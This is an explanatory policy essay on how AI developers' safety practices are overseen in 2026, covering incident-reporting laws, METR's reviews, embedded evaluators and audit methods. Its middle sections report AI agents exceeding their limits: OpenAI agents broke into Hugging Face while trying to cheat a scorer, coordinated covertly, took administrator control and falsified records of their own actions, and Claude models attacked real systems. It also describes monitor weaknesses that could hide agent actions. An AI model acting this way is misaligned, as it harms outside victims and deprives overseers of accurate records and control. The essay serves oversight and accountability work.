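The EU AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. It also lets the European Commission's AI Office demand documents and run its own tests on a model. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, but Meta refused.

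| Law | What it mainly reaches | Deadline for reporting incidents | Protection for whistleblowers | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Documents and models | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement; 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | The EU's general whistleblower law covers reports of violations from August 2026 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |
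| California SB 53 | Documents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Bars retaliation against staff who manage critical safety risks; large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Documents | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | None of its own | January 2027 |

None of these laws provides for an inspector to watch how staff run a test. The reporting deadlines start only when a developer learns of an incident, so a developer that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.

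California's definition of a *critical safety incident* is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts if it comes from a catastrophic risk, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. Breaking into a company and copying its code would probably meet neither test. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count without injuring anyone, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

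SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess or manage critical risks. It may not cover an engineer who maintains a test network and notices an open internet connection, although California's general whistleblower law might still protect her if she reported a violation of the law.

As introduced in 2025, another Californian bill, SB 813, would have given outsiders a larger role. State-approved private bodies would have certified developers' safety practices, and certified developers would have gained some protection from lawsuits.

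### What a reader of a risk report can establish

METR's May 2026 review of one section of Anthropic's February risk report showed how much an expert can learn from a company's own document. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The model scored so high on most of Anthropic's tests of this ability that they were no longer informative. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

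METR considered the survey weak evidence because it was small, its questions were coarse and their framing could influence the answers. METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the report's conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because its own tests supported it and no one had publicly reported the model automating a key field.

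METR could thus show that the evidence did not support the conclusion, and it used some non-public material to catch a counting error. But reading a document can't establish whether the 16 employees judged the model correctly, and is unlikely to reveal a problem that the document's writers don't know about.

The February report had such a gap. Anthropic used filters to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talked to the models and rated their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges, according to Anthropic's next risk report, published on 14 August and covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the filters and the log of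 what they would have flagged, so the usual records contained no sign of a problem.

Anthropic then had a model search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic staff or from people testing the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clear misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have caused harm, but that other unknown problems of the same kind now seemed more likely. It also raised the estimate of biological risk in its February report from "very low" to "low", because the report had not considered the contractor platforms. METR had reviewed a different section and had no reason to look there.

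No outside organisation reviewed the August report. A trust that helps govern Anthropic could have required a review but did not. Instead, Anthropic gave a Claude model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it whether the draft left out or misrepresented anything. The model produced three criticisms in 24 minutes. Two of them were that one section was more reassuring than the full record supported and that Anthropic had removed an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair. The exercise shows that internal messages are useful for checking a document, but Anthropic built the reviewer, chose what it could access and set its question.

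### A proposal to audit the whole company

Seven months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) had proposed giving independent auditors this kind of access. They would check a company's safety and security claims, and examine the company as a whole instead of one model at a time. They would see how it trains models and allocates computing power, read records of how it makes decisions, and interview staff. They would also cover models that the company uses only internally.

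The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit:

- **AAL-1** matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess a particular system.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more non-public information, so that they depend less on the company's statements and can assess risks across the company.
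- **AAL-3** has auditors take still less for granted. It isn't yet feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any significant deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommended the first level for all frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the leading ones. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, for example after a new release or a serious incident. This matters because an AI company can change its models and software within days, whereas an airline usually keeps the same aircraft for years.

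The proposal would stop companies from shopping around for lenient auditors, but it leaves open who should pay them, calling only for urgent work on alternatives to payment by the company. In Gujarat, central payment was only one of the changes that together made auditors more truthful. Several of the proposal's co-authors work for organisations that assess AI companies and could gain business from mandatory audits.

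The top level is defined by how well auditors can rule out deception, but a company can also mislead them by being wrong. Anthropic believed its tests had no internet connection and would have honestly told auditors so. An auditor could have found the mistake only by trying the connection or asking who had last tried it.

### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The cases below all became public between July and September 2026. Where a source gives only a month, the delay is a range.

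| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and how | When the developer knew | When the public knew | Delay until the developer knew | Delay until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, in its own systems | 20 July | 16 July for the breach, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 9 days | 5 and 10 days |
| Claude models break into three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | 24 July | 30 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | 91–120 days for the earliest |
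| An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Anthropic, while collecting transcripts for METR | August | September | 6–8 months | 7–9 months |
| Contractor platforms run without biological filters | May 2025 to April 2026 | Unknown | Apparently April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | About 11 months | About 15 months |
| Contractors use Anthropic's models without permission | Several weeks up to April 2026 | An outsider, who tipped off Anthropic | April 2026 | 14 August 2026 | Unknown, probably weeks | Unknown, but 106–135 days after Anthropic knew |

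Meta also disclosed that one of its models had broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which gives no date for the event. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests. In that case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

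As far as the published accounts show, no regulator discovered any of the cases in the table. A victim noticed one and an outsider reported another. Anthropic found the break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted a search, and found the January case only because METR needed transcripts. Much as with the FAA's special audit of Boeing, people searched thoroughly after an accident, when they knew where to look.

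The developers told the victims quickly once they knew about a break-in. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it recognised the connection. Anthropic began contacting the three organisations three days after identifying the incidents, and the two it could reach had not noticed anything. Most of the delay came before the developers knew, when the evidence was already in their records.

### OpenAI's early warnings

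OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives the dates:

- **Around 26 May:** an internal team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised on a shared internal service. It also saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- **27 June:** a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to a test of hacking ability and saw that agents were using the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test need not stop.
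- **5 July:** another alert followed the failure of the shared service. Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it, and they took it offline.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with some new restrictions.

The break-in began on 11 July, 46 days after the first of these observations and 14 days after staff decided to let the test continue. By July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate that agents were communicating with each other, or what it meant. The team that saw it in May evidently had no reliable way to tell them. Similarly, the office overseeing ValuJet had not seen a critical summary compiled at FAA headquarters.

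The monitoring worked fairly well, since the alert of 27 June came one day after agents first took administrator control, but the decision that followed was a mistake. A test of hacking ability is supposed to produce activity that looks like hacking, so staff probably had an innocent explanation for the alert, just as there had seemed to be one for the rust at Davis-Besse.

OpenAI has reversed the burden of proof for serious alerts, so staff are now expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company tested this on an incident it already understood, and the estimate assumes that whoever received the alert would have acted on it.

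OpenAI did not realise at first that its agents were responsible for the attack. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, OpenAI's systems raised another alert, about agents breaking into its infrastructure, and investigators found stolen Hugging Face credentials. Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel those credentials and heard that they were already cancelled.

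METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had a task that an unnoticed flaw in the test made impossible to solve as intended. They looked for ways to cheat the software that scored them, and attacked mainly to find out how it worked. Some recognised that this was outside their task and did it anyway.

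OpenAI had partly taught its models to behave this way. In one training run, agents that couldn't use the proper tools increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, and some received rewards for results they obtained by doing so. Better containment might have stopped the attack, but it would not have changed what training had rewarded. Even if different training had made the agents less likely to attack, the on-call staff would still have needed to know when to stop a test.

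### What six days at OpenAI could cover

METR's investigation produced the most detailed outside account of any of these incidents. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

The original plan was for a single two-day visit. For the first two visits, OpenAI provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out the limits of this selection, and on the third visit it received almost 1,200, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. If OpenAI had not invited the investigators back, they would have seen at most 22% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts they eventually had. The investigators revised the report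 substantially after each return visit.

Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so METR had AI agents do much of the reading. It warned that the agents had made errors that METR did not notice for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model and one of the two that took part in the attack. The other model had carried out most of the attack, but the investigators couldn't run it because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

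The records were not fully reliable, because agents had falsified some entries about their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious experiments with falsification and thought large-scale falsification unlikely, but could not rule it out. Airlines that analyse flight recorder data do not normally have to check whether the crew altered it.

OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry, which excluded the earlier warning signs in training, how well the safeguards worked, how OpenAI had investigated the incident, and whether its remedies were adequate. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR stated that the report disclosed any other important removals. METR acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of the wording, but it stood by its conclusions.

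The investigation therefore explains the agents' behaviour much better than the behaviour of OpenAI's staff. OpenAI is the only source for what is known about the decision of 27 June, and no outsider has published an account based on interviews with the people who made it. For a full investigation, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In September Anthropic agreed to an eight-week METR investigation of its own incidents, shortly before developers promised to host embedded evaluators.

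### Anthropic's unchecked connection

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) traces the break-ins during its cybersecurity tests to a simpler mistake. An outside company, Irregular, had built the test environments. In each test, the model was told that it was in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, it did have internet access, and neither company had checked. Nobody watched the logs as the tests ran.

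Anthropic usually had software review only a sample of such transcripts afterwards, as it acknowledged in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Its search in July covered 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six of them, or about one in 23,500. If it had reviewed a random 1% of runs (an invented figure), its chance of including at least one of the six would have been

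1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 6%.

Reviewing 10% would have raised the chance to about 47%. Sampling can reveal a common habit, such as leaving a network unchecked, but is a poor way to find the rare run in which the habit does harm. Checking the connection once before the tests would have taken far less work than reading any of the transcripts.

Even the full search missed the January break-in, because the AI agents used to find the relevant runs overlooked a set that also had internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

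The August post describes other weaknesses in how Anthropic's staff worked. By spring 2026, staff were creating training tasks faster than the company could check them. When Anthropic stopped all changes for about a month in April, it found problems in more than 10% of the tasks in use. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in training. At the end of August, Anthropic was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than it now required.

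These practices were unsafe, but it is unclear whether they were practical drift, because Anthropic has not explained whether its staff once verified that test networks were closed and later stopped, or had never done so. The tests were deliberately run without the usual cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do. That left the closed network as the main protection, and nobody had checked that it was closed.

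Anthropic changed its mind about how much blame the models deserved. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of *alignment*, which is how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. The models, it thought, had attacked real systems because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September, after rerunning parts of the tests with altered evidence, Anthropic concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited their task:

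- **Claude Opus 4.7** recognised that its target was a real company, assumed that it was allowed to attack it, and carried on.
- **Claude Mythos 5** kept describing its surroundings as a simulation despite considerable evidence that they were real.
- **An internal research model** stopped when it realised that its target was real, but in most of the reruns it continued.

Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about its models' beliefs based on what they had written. The same problem affects monitoring. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because it relied on the model's account of where it was. Other new monitors, which can block actions before they happen, caught the break-in when Anthropic tested them.

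Anthropic's August risk report relied partly on automated monitoring to argue that the company would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic had not noticed real break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure made it look. The objection is fair for outside tests, which Anthropic admits its monitoring work had missed. It is weaker for the company's internal coding agents, which Anthropic monitored more closely, though nobody outside the company has tested how well that monitoring works. After the incidents, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" to reflect its uncertainty.

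American authorities' inquiries were still at an early stage in late August. The Alabama attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack about five weeks after the company's disclosure, and other states' attorneys general asked it to preserve internal documents. Subpoenas could produce the messages behind the decision of 27 June, which METR's investigation did not cover.

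## September to December 2026: outside evaluators inside AI companies

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and for most of that time they saw only transcripts the company had selected. An *embedded evaluator* is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with continuing access to its staff and systems, much as a bank examiner does at a large bank. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators. By mid-November both companies had signed agreements, but the access they offered differed greatly.

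### Two pledges and a one-page accord

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his pledge in an essay that also called for slower development of the most advanced models. He said outside evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. He spoke of "employee-like access" to internal systems, and days later OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

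On 29 September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes it as a set of voluntary steps, including work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". President Trump called the accord morally binding, but the one-page document did not explain how the reviews should work. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) pointed out that the accord also did not specify who would pay the evaluators or what they could see.

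Anthropic named its first embedded evaluator the same month: Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty was to test models, attack them to find weaknesses and assess whether they behaved as intended. The two companies had not yet settled what Faculty could see or how it would report.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

Evaluators had reason to want the promises in writing. In 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that OpenAI had the final say on which material from outside assessors went into its system cards. When METR tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it, as METR (2026) disclosed in the post. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026)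 says that the EU's Code of Practice calls for evaluators to have "appropriate" access without defining the term.

Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, after the September promises, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. But it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

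Both companies feared that outside evaluators working in their offices would carry secrets to a rival. The safeguards under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The security worry has some basis. METR's *Updates*, its list of publications, records that attackers stole one of its access keys earlier in 2026 and later probed its public systems, although METR believed they had reached nothing sensitive. But an employee watching an evaluator would also see which colleagues talk to the evaluator. Limiting evaluators to one company at a time would also be difficult while so few people can do the work.

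The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. For example, a model's architecture, or internal design, can affect whether the model reasons in text that people can read, and therefore whether anyone can monitor that reasoning. An evaluator who is not allowed to see the architecture can still test the model and read its transcripts, but she may not learn why its reasoning has become harder to follow.

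In September evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI. The letter called for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR added that developers should allow private interviews with staff, and that evaluators should be able to publish promptly and tell readers about any redactions or limits on access.

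### Six METR employees at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Reuters reported that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee who notices a bad habit on her team therefore knows she is allowed to tell METR about it.

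Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can still require METR to leave out information in narrowly defined categories. METR may then publicly disagree, as long as it does not reveal the information.

Other evaluators get less. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
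- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact their reports, and they may publicly challenge the redactions.
- In the third, they have employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those in the second.

METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, has first-tier access. Its task is to review what Anthropic's August risk report says about chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the review.

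The tiers let a company find out whether a new evaluator can keep secrets before giving it access to more systems. They also give the evaluator a reason to be agreeable, since the company decides who gets more access. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

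Around the beginning of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, while it was still negotiating with evaluators. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him, and only verbally, was the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him which statements were at issue or when he had made them. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reprinted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI had told him that he spoke too much to outside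 safety organisations. He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The three researchers wrote to OpenAI's safety committees that Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before he shared anything, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*.

OpenAI denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement of 9 October, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said the three had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said its investigation had also found a serious breach of trust beyond what their letter described, but did not say what this was. It added that it remained committed to embedded assessors and would announce contracts within weeks.

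Neither account gives an outsider enough information to decide who is right. A company may dismiss people for mishandling secrets with good reason or as a pretext. Either way, the dismissals could make evaluators' work harder. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote on X that his former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their phones for messages to outsiders. If employees don't know what their colleagues did wrong, they can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and cautious employees will avoid them all.

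### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each of which has its own task. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as unreleased models, training data and monitoring systems.

Apollo will assess whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers. It will test four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that tough tests do not provoke it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for its results. Transluce is judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire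 studies what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers make them safer.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the announcements at length, including Apollo's rule about conversations with employees. Apollo may publish information based on such a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it (the agreement calls this an *attestation*) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

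Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team often switches off a monitor to finish jobs faster. Apollo can report the gaps if the monitoring records show them, but otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm her account. This rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, and an evaluator should check such a claim anyway. But it works worst for habits that leave no record, which are the ones an evaluator most needs people to describe. OpenAI may also work out from the request who talked, particularly if Apollo has spoken to only a few people on that team.

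Apollo can freely interview only employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to talk to other employees. At a nuclear plant, by contrast, any worker can take an allegation straight to the resident inspector.

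The main terms compare as follows, with a dash where the published accounts leave a point open:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | Goodfire at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 6 | 6 | — | — | — |
| **Duration** | — | 4 months | — | 6 weeks, and about 8 more intended in early 2027 | — |
| **Systems** | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams can see | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | Models, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | Selected models, alignment tests and their results | Models' internal workings during training |
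| **Staff** | Anthropic encourages employees to share information | Approved employees; others only with OpenAI's involvement | — | Researchers who can provide context | — |
| **Who sets the questions** | METR | Apollo and OpenAI agreed on four claims | METR, within the chosen run | Transluce and OpenAI agreed on the scope | Goodfire and OpenAI agreed on the scope |
| **Who pays** | METR takes no fee | — | METR takes no fee | — | — |
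| **Company's control over publication** | Redactions in narrow categories | Redactions, and the attestation rule | Redactions | Redactions, and no public results on internal-only models | Redactions |
| **Checks whether the company follows its own safety rules** | Safety practices are in scope | No | No | No | No |

Critics compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. Korbak called the September pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly withdrawing. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord, without mentioning Altman's pledge. He also praised the choice of partners and thought their investigations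 valuable.

OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. Apollo may well learn more about secret misbehaviour by concentrating on it for four months than by examining the company more broadly. But a narrow assessment works only if someone has already guessed where the problem is. None of the four assessments examines how OpenAI's staff respond to alerts, so none covers the decision of 27 June to let the hacking test continue.

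METR had proposed a broad survey of misaligned behaviour, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that the agreed scope is narrower. The two organisations had also agreed in principle on another assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, but had not settled what it would cover.

### Who pays, and how much six people can see

METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment from the companies for this work, though they give it access to models and free use of them. METR can afford this because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Most evaluators don't have that kind of funding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asked CNBC, "Who is paying for these companies to do their work?"

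Assessors can lose independence through other ties besides fees. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that they may own shares in companies where they used to work, or hope for a job at the company they are assessing. In Goodfire's case, OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a client's interest in buying its assessor still puts the assessor in an awkward position.

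The Gujarat trial fixed two problems with factory audits by no longer letting factories choose or pay their auditors. METR's refusal of fees removes the payment problem, but Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their evaluators.

Another objection is that the team is too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He thought employee-level access would give the team more documents than it could read while also designing its own tests, and much would go unreviewed.

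The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had a combined 18 working days at OpenAI. Six people working full time for four months would have about 520, nearly 30 times as many. The NRC keeps only two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant. But a plant's equipment and procedures change slowly, whereas Anthropic's staff were at one point creating training tasks faster than the company could check them.

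The six can have AI models read the documents for them, as METR did in August, at the risk of errors that nobody notices. They can also leave most of the documents unread and follow up what employees tell them, which makes the rules about talking to staff more important than the size of the team. Neither approach overcomes the weakness of the tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative about how a model behaves outside test settings.

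### What the first teams found

Small trials had already shown that outsiders could find faults that a company's own staff had missed. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring system and reported several new weaknesses in March 2026. For three weeks from 21 July, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood did the same at OpenAI. They also found weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors.

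The researchers worked under strict conditions at OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI computers they used stayed in the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on 22 October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the researchers could not disclose what it redacted. The company said it had fixed every weakness that affected its working safeguards, but the researchers had not checked this claim.

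METR also reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report after its publication. The first review, on misalignment in high-stakes settings, appeared on 20 October, and the second, on automated research and development, on 5 November. METR calls both external reviews. It used the same term for its review in May, before any of its staff had moved into Anthropic's offices, so the two later reviews don't show what the embedded team adds.

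As of 23 November, five weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR's list contained nothing labelled as the embedded team's work. Anthropic had also agreed in September to an eight-week investigation of its own break-ins, and the list contained no report from that either. It is too soon for either gap to be suspicious. If Apollo began as soon as OpenAI announced its agreement, its four months will end in March 2027.

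### Should the government send its own inspectors?

All these agreements are voluntary, and a company could let one lapse after an unwelcome report. Shortly before the November midterm elections, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, proposed that the US government back independent evaluators and secure their access. The evaluators would investigate incidents when the government asked, and a few would stay at each company permanently to read Slack, look through logs, talk to executives and warn officials of imminent danger.

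Leicht gives four reasons for using evaluators instead of officials. The government has too few experts. Several departments are fighting over AI policy, and expertise built up in one would be wasted if another won, whereas evaluators could work for any of them. Evaluators also know the companies' culture, while safety teams would avoid officials. Finally, he thinks that putting officials inside private companies would give the state too much power over business, citing China, where the Communist Party does this across most of industry.

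Leicht's plan could start without a law. If something went wrong, a White House official would call the company and tell it to admit the evaluators, and Leicht thinks companies preparing to go public would not risk refusing. He calls this arrangement objectionable but sees no better one available. It also depends on officials being willing to call. Trump had just praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and an administration that trusts the companies may not ask them to admit evaluators.

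Leicht also worries about capture, because evaluators who get on well with a company's staff are less likely to confront them. He expects the danger to shrink once the government requires the evaluations, because companies could no longer refuse them. Rotating evaluators and training more of them would also help, but he admits that evaluators would still have blind spots. The government would then have to oversee them, which takes some of the expertise it lacks, and he leaves this as an open problem. He also warns against relying on a single organisation. He thinks METR is closest to being able to do the whole job and that Apollo is making progress towards that.

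The argument for government inspectors is that they have legal powers that evaluators invited by a company lack. NRC resident inspectors can enter a plant by right, and the NRC can order it to shut down. A company can't decline to renew an inspector's contract because it dislikes her report, and she can talk to its workers without its approval. Leicht may also overestimate how much staff would avoid officials, since many whistleblowers took their concerns about Boeing to the FAA in 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can hire people able to test frontier models, though it works with the companies' consent. Legal powers don't prevent regulatory capture, which happened at the FAA office that oversaw Southwest.

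The two approaches can be combined. Leicht suggests that the government could hire evaluators under contract or turn some of their organisations into federally funded research centres. Either option would also settle who pays for the evaluators' work.

Congress had not settled the matter, though METR's president, Chris Painter, gave the Senate written testimony on 30 September about the Hugging Face attack and similar risks across the industry. Leicht wanted to add language from a bill called the FRONTIER Act to an unpublished draft by Senators Thune and Klobuchar, but doubted that Congress would act in time. Some states moved sooner, and according to Leicht, California had just joined a few others in adopting a scheme for private organisations to verify developers' safety practices.

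California also sued OpenAI in mid-November. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reported. If the case goes ahead, a court could order OpenAI to hand over the Slack messages that its four assessors are not allowed to read.

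## How each detection method would work at an AI developer

A court can order a company to hand over its internal messages, but usually only after something has gone wrong. Regulators in other industries developed their methods to find unsafe practices earlier. This section uses an invented case to compare how those methods would work at an AI developer.

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests of AI agents a month. Before each test, an engineer must confirm that the test network is isolated from the internet by trying to reach an outside website from inside it. If the attempt fails, she signs a form. In 50 of the tests, an engineer signs the form even though nobody made the attempt.

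Most of the time this does no harm. If 1% of the networks have an open connection by mistake, one of the 50 unchecked tests will run on such a network about every two months, and even then the agent might not use the connection. Engineers could easily take the shortcut for months without seeing anything go wrong, which is how practical drift begins.

### Forms and network logs

An auditor who reads the forms finds 1,000 signatures for 1,000 tests and has nothing to report, and reading more forms would not help. SabreTech's work cards likewise had signatures for safety caps that nobody had fitted.

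She needs a record that the engineer does not write. In this case the firewall, which separates the test network from the internet, logs every attempt to get through. A real check leaves an attempt in the log shortly before the test begins, and a skipped check leaves none. If the auditor picks 60 tests at random and compares each form with the log, her chance of finding at least one skipped check is

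1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%.

One mismatch proves that a form was false, but a sample of 60 gives only a rough idea of how many other forms are false. She would find three on average, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%. If she compares all 1,000 tests, she will find all 50, provided the logs are complete. Once she has written a script, comparing all 1,000 takes little more work than comparing 60.

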